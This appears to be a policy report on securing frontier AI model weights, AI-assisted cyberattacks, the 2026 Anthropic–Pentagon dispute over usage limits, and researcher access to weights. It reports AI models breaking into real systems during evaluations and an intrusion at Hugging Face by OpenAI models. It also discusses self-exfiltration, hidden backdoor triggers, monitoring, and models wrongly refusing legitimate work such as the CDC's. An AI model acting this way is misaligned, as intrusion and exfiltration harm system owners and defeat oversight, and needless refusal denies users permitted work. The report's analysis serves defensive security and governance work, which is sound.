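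Thiergart and colleagues plan for RAND's strongest class of attack, in which about 1,000 experts work for years with up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a company that has almost fully automated its AI research. They argue that such a company would get a growing share of a model's value from using it internally rather than from selling access to it. It could then disconnect the model from the internet, which a company that depends on income from its public chatbot cannot do.

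The SL5 network is air-gapped. It can link several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The network contains "weight enclaves", isolated sections for machines that need direct access to the weights. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and programmers cannot run commands interactively. AI models that write and run their own experiments do so in confined environments outside the enclaves.

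The buildings follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Staff enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops an intruder from slipping in behind them. Staff may not bring in wireless devices. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a nearby spy could use to recover data.

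Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve operations on the weights. If one authorised employee in 100 secretly worked for a foreign state, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be spies about once in 10,000 times. The protection is weaker if a foreign service can recruit a second employee or influence which employees are paired.

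The draft acknowledges gaps. It requires all outside data to be held in a separate area for screening, but nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. Many defences against spies would also hinder an AI model that tried to copy itself out, but the draft contains no measures specifically for that threat. Current AI chips lack some of the protection the draft specifies, and chipmakers need years to add it.

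### Why the draft builds on NIST's catalogue

Most of the draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that civilian agencies and the Pentagon already use. Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for this approach: high-security organisations have long experience with the catalogue, those that already follow it can add the changes to their existing controls, and readers can see at once what is new.

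Many controls in the catalogue leave blanks for each organisation to fill. Control PE-3(8), for example, requires double-door entrances at locations the organisation chooses, and the draft specifies every entrance to and exit from the protected area. A benefits office can use control AC-4 to stop case files from leaving, while the draft uses it to keep unscreened data out of the SL5 network.

The overlay is incomplete. Later versions will build on the Pentagon's Impact Level 6, which covers information up to Secret. The construction rules have no direct equivalent in NIST's catalogue, so the draft sets them out separately.

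### Making the weights too slow to steal

Frontier models are very large files, but their answers are usually small, so the draft limits how much data can leave an enclave each day. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should still hold after a thief has got past the other defences.

At one gigabit per second, an attacker could steal a terabyte of weights in about 2.2 hours. At ten gigabytes a day, the theft would take 100 days, giving the defenders more time to notice. The draft does not set a transfer limit, because the right limit depends on the model's size and how quickly the company can detect a theft.

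The same limit affects other data very differently:

| Data leaving the enclave | Size | At one gigabit per second | At ten gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 100 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter of the size | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 25 days |
| A short document explaining how to train the model | 60 kilobytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | Half a second |
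| A detailed record of the model's internal activity on 5,000 tokens | 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 1 day |
| Two billion chatbot answers of two kilobytes each | 4 terabytes | 8.9 hours | 400 days |

The second row shows why a company must base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing. Engineers can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, and a thief may accept slightly worse answers to finish 75 days sooner.

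The limit does almost nothing to protect know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that people can pass on a valuable training method in a conversation or a short written description. They estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that steals the methods can therefore save a lot of computing power without stealing the weights. Protecting this knowledge means dividing it among staff so that few people know all of it, which makes collaboration harder.

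Research on the model's inner workings would also become harder. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. Each token then creates two megabytes of data, so ten gigabytes cover only 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words. Researchers could analyse the data inside the enclave instead, but every new program would need to be tested and signed first. A small change that now takes a minute might take much longer.

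The limit would also make it harder for companies to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large updates, and those above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that exchanging updates once a day could work but admit that such training may prove infeasible. For ordinary use inside the company, they propose sending out only final answers or summaries and keeping the model's long reasoning text in the enclave.

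RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits in 2024. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Each position makes sense for some systems. A model that plans experiments for a few hundred researchers may fit within ten gigabytes of output a day, but a chatbot that answers two billion questions a day does not. Even spread over 100 sites, the chatbot's traffic would come to 40 gigabytes a day per site. A thief with full control of one site's output could then remove a terabyte in 25 days.

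### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented attacks on AI companies in these two years did not need 1,000 experts. The people who copied American models by collecting their answers used customer accounts and resellers. The intruder at Hugging Face, later found to be a group of OpenAI's models, got in through a malicious dataset. Fewer cases of weight theft are public. RAND knew of one earlier leak of a leading model's weights that nobody could undo, and possibly a second. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company confirmed in January 2024.

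AI systems under test caused several other intrusions. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Britain's AI Security Institute also had an incident while testing an agent. The institute had switched off the model's usual safeguards and not restricted its internet access, according to ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. It named human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage.

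Criminals and states have also been using AI. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI companies had found state-associated groups using AI tools in their cyber operations. In September, Martin wrote that a record number of software fixes had not brought a comparable rise in attacks. But on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open-weight models or with access from illegal resellers. They worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the NCSC believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all of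 the attacks it had seen.

This is good evidence about common attacks but weak evidence about rare ones, because the NCSC could count only attacks that somebody had noticed. RAND notes that most advanced state operations go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the operations they knew about had never become public. A state that had copied a developer's weights would also have strong reasons to keep it secret.

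In early December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the calculation of risk for all organisations. Good basic practice is still the right defence, but a company that takes a month to install a security fix may be too slow, because an AI-assisted attacker may need only a day to exploit the flaw.

### State-grade protection or the basics

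In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of RAND's scale, argues for preparing now to protect AI systems from hostile states, because the United States would need years to get ready if national security suddenly depended on it. A company cannot quickly put up a shielded building or redesign a chip after it discovers that its new model is dangerous. The country also cannot rely on companies' own incentives. For example, a backdoor that a foreign state hides in a model for use in wartime does not reduce the developer's peacetime profits.

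Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them all straight away. This answers the objection that state-grade protection would slow research, since a company can prepare a secure building while its staff keep working as before. The preparations still cost money, and Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need tens of billions of dollars.

Supporters of basic measures reply that most organisations have not yet implemented them properly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and deceptive messages gave even the weakest class of attacker a feasible way in. States use easy routes too. According to the NCSC's chief, hostile states are behind 75% of cyberattacks on British infrastructure (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). The agency expects AI to help attackers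 exploit known flaws in old technology in that infrastructure at scale by 2028. An organisation targeted by a state can therefore still gain most from installing updates.

How strong an attacker to plan for depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. In a hypothetical example, protection against state attackers costs a leading developer an extra $2 billion a year, and theft of its best model would do $40 billion of harm to the public. The protection is worthwhile for society if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than five percentage points. If a benefits office paid an extra $20 million a year to prevent a leak that would do $30 million of harm, the protection would have to cut the yearly chance of a leak by more than about 67 percentage points. That is possible only if the office would otherwise expect a serious leak in most years.

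The case for preparing is therefore strong for developers whose models could do harm on this scale, but weak for most of their customers. It rests heavily on expert judgement, and the experts are not fully independent of each other. Nevo also worked on both RAND reports about security levels, and the SL5 Task Force took its goal from the first of them. But waiting for a public case of state theft would be a poor way to test their judgement, because the stolen weights could not be taken back.

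A developer preparing for attacks by states still needs basic security. RAND generally recommends that organisations master the measures in one level before moving to the next, but start early on anything that takes years. A company could reasonably order secure chips while it is still fixing its password rules, but it would waste money by building a shielded room if it left a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

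### What only a government can do

Private vetting is probably the weakest part of a company's defence against foreign spies. Under the SL5 draft, every employee fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources private employers may lawfully use. For the two highest levels, it also interviews the employee and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, most often for those with the most access.

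A well-prepared spy could pass all of these checks. A company cannot search an intelligence agency's files for evidence that an applicant has met a foreign handler. Laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff. The draft has not settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but suggest that companies may still need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law.

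Government vetting would help but is not foolproof. RAND includes US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. Vetting would also exclude some talented foreign researchers, as clearance rules already do in military work. A developer could limit this loss by requiring clearances only for the few people who handle the weights directly.

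Governments have other resources that companies cannot buy. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Commercial testers cannot legally or practically imitate all of these methods. Intelligence agencies could also warn a developer that a particular state is trying to recruit its staff. If the government cooperated, companies might get access to stronger encryption devices and to a programme that certifies trusted chip suppliers.

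A company can take most of the other measures without such help, including removing old accounts, requiring two people to approve access, and keeping its model weights off laptops.

### What evidence would settle the level

An organisation can use RAND's scale to find what security it probably needs against a given attacker, but not to find which attacker to expect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that one organisation may sensibly choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and level 2 for its research methods. The same applies to the four groups of users. The levels below are reasonable starting points on current evidence. For users who hold no weights, they indicate only the strength of attacker to plan for.

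| User and asset | Starting point | Evidence that would justify a change |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer with weights that could do severe harm | SL3 now, work towards SL4 and preparations for SL5 | Intelligence about state attempts, and exercises in which government teams try to take the weights |
| Business using a hosted model | SL2 | Breaches at businesses that had the basic measures working properly |
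| University with public data and open-weight models | SL2 | Break-ins sorted by what the intruder took and how |
| University with a company's closed weights | The same level as the company | Tests of whether narrower access would be enough for the research |
| Civilian agency with personal records | SL2 for routine tools, SL3 for records that insiders or criminals could sell | Investigations showing how much effort intruders spent |
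| Armed forces using a model in operations | SL4, and SL5 for the few systems a state would most want | Classified records of attempts, and attacks on equipment that an enemy might capture |

For most rows, better incident reports would help a lot in choosing a security level. Useful reports would list the basic measures the victim had in place, because a careful organisation can learn little about whether it needs SL3 from a breach through an unprotected account. They would also cover failed attacks. If 50 universities reported 1,000 attempts and only the universities without two-step login lost data, most of the 50 would have no reason to pay for stronger protection.

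The evidence for leading developers is harder to get. A foreign state working over several years might still steal a model that a government team failed to steal in one exercise. A team that succeeded using leaked passwords and a forgotten server would show that the developer still has SL2 work to do. If the team succeeded only by recruiting two employees and using a secret software flaw, the case for SL5 would be much stronger.

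## Who decides what a delivered model may do

Even if a model is secure against attackers, its supplier may have trained it to refuse some of its rightful user's requests, and the contract may forbid some lawful uses. An advertising agency that dislikes these limits can change suppliers within days, but an army that has built a model into its planning software needs much longer. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after they failed to agree on which of them sets the limits.

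### One model under different terms

Judge Rita Lin compared two versions of Claude in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in one of the two lawsuits. Neither side disputed these facts:

| | Public Claude | Claude Gov, for national security users |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | A monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
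| Usage policy | Users agree to avoid uses for which Claude is not ready | Fewer limits: the Pentagon's terms allow offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but ban mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| Enforcement | By contract and through the safeguards | By contract only |

Anthropic also trains the public version to follow human values and intentions, and some of that version's protections carry over to Claude Gov. But Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the Pentagon's usage policy and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. If an officer used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of American protesters, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a journalist or a whistleblower.

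Claude had passed demanding security checks by then. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon authorised Claude for FedRAMP High work and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive unclassified information. In July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. These approvals concerned security requirements, while the two bans, which were in the Pentagon's terms throughout, were control requirements.

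The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a simpler problem in 2025, when the public version it was using refused some of its prompts. An epidemiologist and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions about a pathogen, so limits that suit the general public can obstruct a health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to give the CDC suitable access. Lin found no evidence in the record that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even careless.

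### Fewer refusals for vetted users

Suppliers can make the same kind of exception for private organisations whose work looks suspicious. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which deploys its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave access to government partners. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the model that spring.

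Vetting helps because a safeguard can judge a request by little except its text, as the investigators at Hugging Face found. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests a day to analyse malicious code, 200 of them from attackers. A filter that blocks all 10,000 stops 9,800 legitimate requests. Now suppose that vetted organisations send 4,000 of the requests and that only four of these come from an attacker, perhaps through a stolen account. If the provider lifts the block for this group, it answers 3,996 legitimate requests and four harmful ones.

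The other 5,804 legitimate requests stay blocked. Many would probably come from small firms, students and foreign researchers who find it hard to prove who they are. The supplier also decides whom to trust and can later withdraw that trust. If it hosts the model, it can watch for misuse and close an account the same day. A security company may accept this supervision in exchange for fewer refusals. The Pentagon did not want to be supervised, and it objected even to limits that Anthropic could not enforce.

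### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

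Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing laws were not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

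Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the Pentagon did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Anthropic is both essential and a danger to national security.

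Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and Pentagon units then got 180 days to remove its products. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

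Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because one of the laws sends all challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin, in California, suspended the government's measures in her case on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

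### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, report that she entered final judgment and cancelled the designation. She also blocked Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which explains part of the conflict:

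| | Law in the California case | Law in the Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, or extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Anthropic does not fit the definition | Anthropic fits the definition |

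The D.C. Circuit case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the law covers even a supplier that limits its product openly and for good reasons.

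Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, like the other items in a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her conclusion that Congress did not mean to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

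Henderson has the better reading of the list, because the majority's definition covers far too much. It would cover a mapmaker that sells the Pentagon a product without street names for one region, since the mapmaker has skilfully arranged the product and declined to provide a function. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after it had written "adversary" in the other law, and probably meant the change. That is a good argument about who can pose a risk, but it has little bearing on what they must do to pose one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the law's legislative history supports a narrower meaning than the dictionary definition the majority used.

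The courts also disagreed about motive, which different wording cannot explain. The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage in which the majority noted that the Pentagon gave Anthropic more work during the years it campaigned for AI safety. Lin held that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied on the Pentagon's four-page justification, in which Michael wrote that Anthropic had become an unacceptable threat partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

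Amodei's refusal was itself a public statement, so the order of events fits both explanations. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the Pentagon would have excluded a company that refused quietly. The government says it would have. Michael's memo counts against that claim, because it described the risk before the dispute became public as "potentially manageable". His friendly email of 4 March also counts against it, because officials rarely try to close a deal with a supplier they expect to commit sabotage.

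On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon and its contractors must keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's judgment leaves civilian agencies free to use it.

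### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can change the law and replace the government, but cannot replace a company's board. If each supplier adds its own limits, an officer has to know the law and the terms of every product in a system. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

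Vague limits make this uncertainty worse. If a model proposes 40 targets and a soldier approves them all within a minute, or 1.5 seconds for each, a company could reasonably call that autonomous warfare, and an officer could reasonably reply that a human approved every strike. Under Anthropic's terms, somebody would have to settle that question before the attack. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Lin treated this as an offer of extra flexibility, which is fair, but a commander under fire cannot wait for a company to respond.

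According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor that supplied the system, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the raid that captured Venezuela's president on 3 January 2026. This alarmed Michael at the Pentagon enough that he doubted the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to its technology's use in the raid. The record in Lin's case does not show whether the executive who raised the concerns doubted the model's ability or the operation's legality.

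Anthropic's best argument is that the maker knows most about how its product fails. An aircraft manufacturer can tell an air force not to fly above a certain height without claiming command of it. The argument works well for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic objected to that use on the grounds that Claude is unreliable. It also implies that the ban on that use should end once tests show that a model is reliable enough.

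Surveillance needs a different argument, because Claude may be too good at it. Anthropic says the law did not anticipate AI. If an analyst spends an hour reading what one person has posted in public, profiling a million people would take about 500 years of full-time work. The expense of that work has protected people even where the law does not. A model could remove that protection without anyone breaking a law, so "any lawful use" would allow something that legislators may never have considered. The weakness of this argument is that it lets a company decide in place of legislators, and another company might choose much worse limits.

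On balance, the Pentagon had good reason not to buy a product whose terms it could not accept, and Lin said it was free to choose another supplier. Whether it also needed the label is a harder question. Refusing to sign a contract with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from systems that other contractors had built, so the Pentagon needed some way to keep it out of them. It could have put a clause in its contracts for those systems. Hegseth's original order went much further and barred contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm.

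### What other suppliers accepted

Other companies soon took the work. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that xAI quickly agreed to supply its Grok model without restrictions. The day after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, which it said prohibited mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract language OpenAI published was weaker than its announcement. The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Hegseth can rewrite the policy. The limit on surveillance covers only "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information", so it does not rule out monitoring with some constraints or the use of public information. OpenAI's terms therefore mostly repeat the rules the Pentagon already follows. They could still be useful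 if they let OpenAI object when the Pentagon breaks those rules, but they would not stop the Pentagon from changing the rules.

In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and accepted "lawful operational use" of their AI. Their agreements support Hegseth's claim that he had other suppliers. They are poor evidence that the companies think the clause is wise, because all eight had just seen what happened to the company that refused it. Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement also applies to these companies.

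The agreements also leave open the technical question of whether a delivered model will carry out every lawful request. A supplier that accepts every lawful use still trains its model, and training determines what the model refuses. If a company signs the clause and then delivers a model that declines to plan air strikes, the Pentagon has a good claim for breach of contract but still can't use the model to plan them.

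### Training, updates and operation

The dispute is easier to judge if one asks when the supplier could interfere. On a closed network there are three possible points:

| When | What the supplier can do | What the Pentagon fears | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | Choose what the model refuses and, in principle, hide a behaviour in it | Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to suit its moral views | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each model before approving it |
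| Through an update | Offer a new model, or decline to | The model could get worse as Anthropic introduces new data | A delivered model does not change, and its replacement goes through the same tests |
| During operation | Nothing technical, though it can put pressure on a contractor or sue | Anthropic could disable or alter the model in the middle of a battle | It has no access to the model, cannot see prompts and has no "kill switch" |

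Anthropic has clearly won the argument over whether it can interfere with Claude's operation after delivery. Michael warned in his memo that the company might disable Claude during a war, but the government backed away from this claim in Lin's court and conceded that Anthropic has no back door. The majority in Washington did not rely on a kill switch either. A provider that hosts a model can disable it, so where the model runs matters more to the Pentagon than most contract promises.

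Pressure on a contractor is a more realistic danger. Anthropic delivers Claude either to the Pentagon or to a contractor that builds it into a larger system. If Anthropic told the contractor that an operation broke the usage policy, the contractor's lawyers might have the system switched off to avoid a lawsuit. There is no evidence that Anthropic ever asked a contractor to do this, and the Pentagon could prevent it with a clause that obliges the contractor to keep the system running.

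Claude could still fail during an operation without anyone interfering. According to Reuters, the judges in the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Such a refusal would surprise troops in the field, but it would result from training months earlier, so cutting the supplier's connection would not prevent it. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The CDC's experience shows that this can happen, but the CDC was using the public version, so its experience is weak evidence about Claude Gov.

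Each side is partly right about updates. Anthropic cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a word processor. It has to train a new model, so the Pentagon can refuse the replacement. But a military that refuses every replacement will fall behind its enemies. As the majority wrote, the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic therefore regains influence whenever the Pentagon wants a new version.

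The Pentagon's case is strongest on training, because reading a model's weights does not reveal everything the model will refuse. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black box. To single out Anthropic, the government needs a reason to think the company is more likely than other suppliers to misuse its position.

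The government's reason is that Anthropic has strong moral views and trains Claude to follow them. This deserves some weight, since a company with no objections has less motive to build in refusals. But a saboteur would be unlikely to announce its objections beforehand. It would sign the "any lawful use" clause, win the Pentagon's trust and hide the restriction in the weights, so signing the clause is poor evidence that a model is safe to use. The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos after the designation, which is hard to explain if officials expected sabotage.

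### What could settle the facts

The Pentagon could learn a good deal about unwanted refusals from acceptance tests, which a product has to pass before the customer takes delivery. The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, but the tests have to be very large to give the assurance a commander would want. If an operation sends 500 requests to a model that wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, there is about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. For that chance to fall to 1%, the model must wrongly refuse only about one request in 50,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 realistic requests with no wrongful refusals.

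Software could generate and run that many requests, though they may resemble each other more than real ones do. Keeping a second supplier's model ready would be cheaper. If each model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, independently of the other, both will refuse the same request once in a million. In practice their refusals would overlap, because developers train their models to avoid similar topics. The Pentagon could measure the overlap by giving both models the same requests.

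Acceptance tests cannot rule out a hidden trigger, since even 150,000 requests will miss it if none contains the trigger phrase. The Pentagon can therefore use the tests to check whether Claude is too cautious much better than to check whether Anthropic is deceiving it. To check for deception, the Pentagon would need to inspect how the supplier trained the model, with records of who changed what.

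If model versions were fixed and verifiable, the Pentagon could tell whether anyone had altered a model since testing it. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights will almost certainly change the hash. The Pentagon can record the hash of the version it tested and compare it with the hash of the version in use. It should do the same for the filters and standing instructions around the model, because these can change the model's answers even if the weights stay the same. A matching hash shows only that the model is the one that passed the tests, so the assurance it gives depends on how good the tests were.

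The Pentagon could avoid being stuck with an old version by keeping that tested version in service while testers examined its replacement. Commanders would switch only after the replacement had passed. If the replacement refused tasks that the old version performed, the Pentagon would have evidence of a specific change and could ask the supplier to explain it.

Contract terms could deal with most of what remains:

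- The supplier lists every intended change in what the model refuses before it delivers a new version.
- The customer may keep using a version it has accepted for a fixed period, such as two years, even if the contract ends earlier.
- Neither the supplier nor a contractor may suspend the model during an operation. They take disputes about its use to a judge or arbitrator with a security clearance afterwards.
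- A supplier that wants to leave helps with the handover, as Amodei offered to do.

Anthropic would give up the most under the third term, since a ruling months later cannot undo a strike or delete what an agency has learned about people. The company would still have a remedy, whereas under "any lawful use" it has none as long as the Pentagon obeys the law.

Hegseth had a legal reason to consider such terms, because both laws allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The majority in Washington accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. That reasoning is persuasive for a short emergency, but less so for a removal that the Pentagon planned to spread over 180 days, which was long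 enough to run tests and draft a clause.

Even perfect tests would not settle whether a supplier should be able to forbid a lawful use. Congress could make that question much less important by passing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. "Any lawful use" would then exclude whatever Congress had banned, and the same limits would apply to all the Pentagon's suppliers, including those that had not asked for limits.

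## Whether researchers need the model weights themselves

A supplier can keep its model's weights secret and still let customers send questions, which is enough for most benefits offices. Researchers who want to know why a model gives a certain answer may have to look inside it or change it, so some ask for the weights. Handing over the weights gives researchers the most freedom and the owner the least control, but there are options between that and only allowing questions.

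### From queries to open weights

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into black-box (queries only), grey-box (some view of the model's internals) and white-box (full view). An owner who grants white-box access will probably want evaluators to work inside a guarded facility. Publicly releasing the weights extends full access to anyone.

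| Access | What researchers can do | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Measure accuracy and bias, look for jailbreaks, compare models | Watch for misuse, block users, repair safeguards, withdraw the model |
| Deeper access through an interface | Also see the probability of each possible word, read some internal activity and retrain the model on their own data | All of the above, and refuse particular requests for internal data |
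| Work inside a guarded facility | Also examine all the weights and alter them to see what changes | Choose who enters, check what leaves and end the visit, but not take back what visitors have learned |
| Open weights | Also run the model anywhere, keep it for good and share altered copies | Sue over the licence, if it can find out who broke it |

Querying a model does not always show what caused its answer. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that may contain several language models, with other processing before and after them. If a chatbot never mentions a certain massacre, a political scientist who can only ask it questions cannot tell whether its training or a separate filter is responsible. With the weights, she could run the model without the filter and find out.

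She might not need her own copy of the weights for that. An interface that bypassed the filter would be enough, and one that let her alter the model's internal activity could support more ambitious experiments. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations currently have only query access.

Researchers cannot answer some questions with the weights alone. A historian who suspects that a model learned a false claim from one newspaper, for example, needs the training data. Full openness is possible but rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe, but a public consortium in Switzerland has released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

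### The case for release

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims without asking permission. Z.ai said the coding ability of its open-weight GLM-5.2 was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. CAISI could have bought access from Z.ai, but Z.ai would then have received the test questions.

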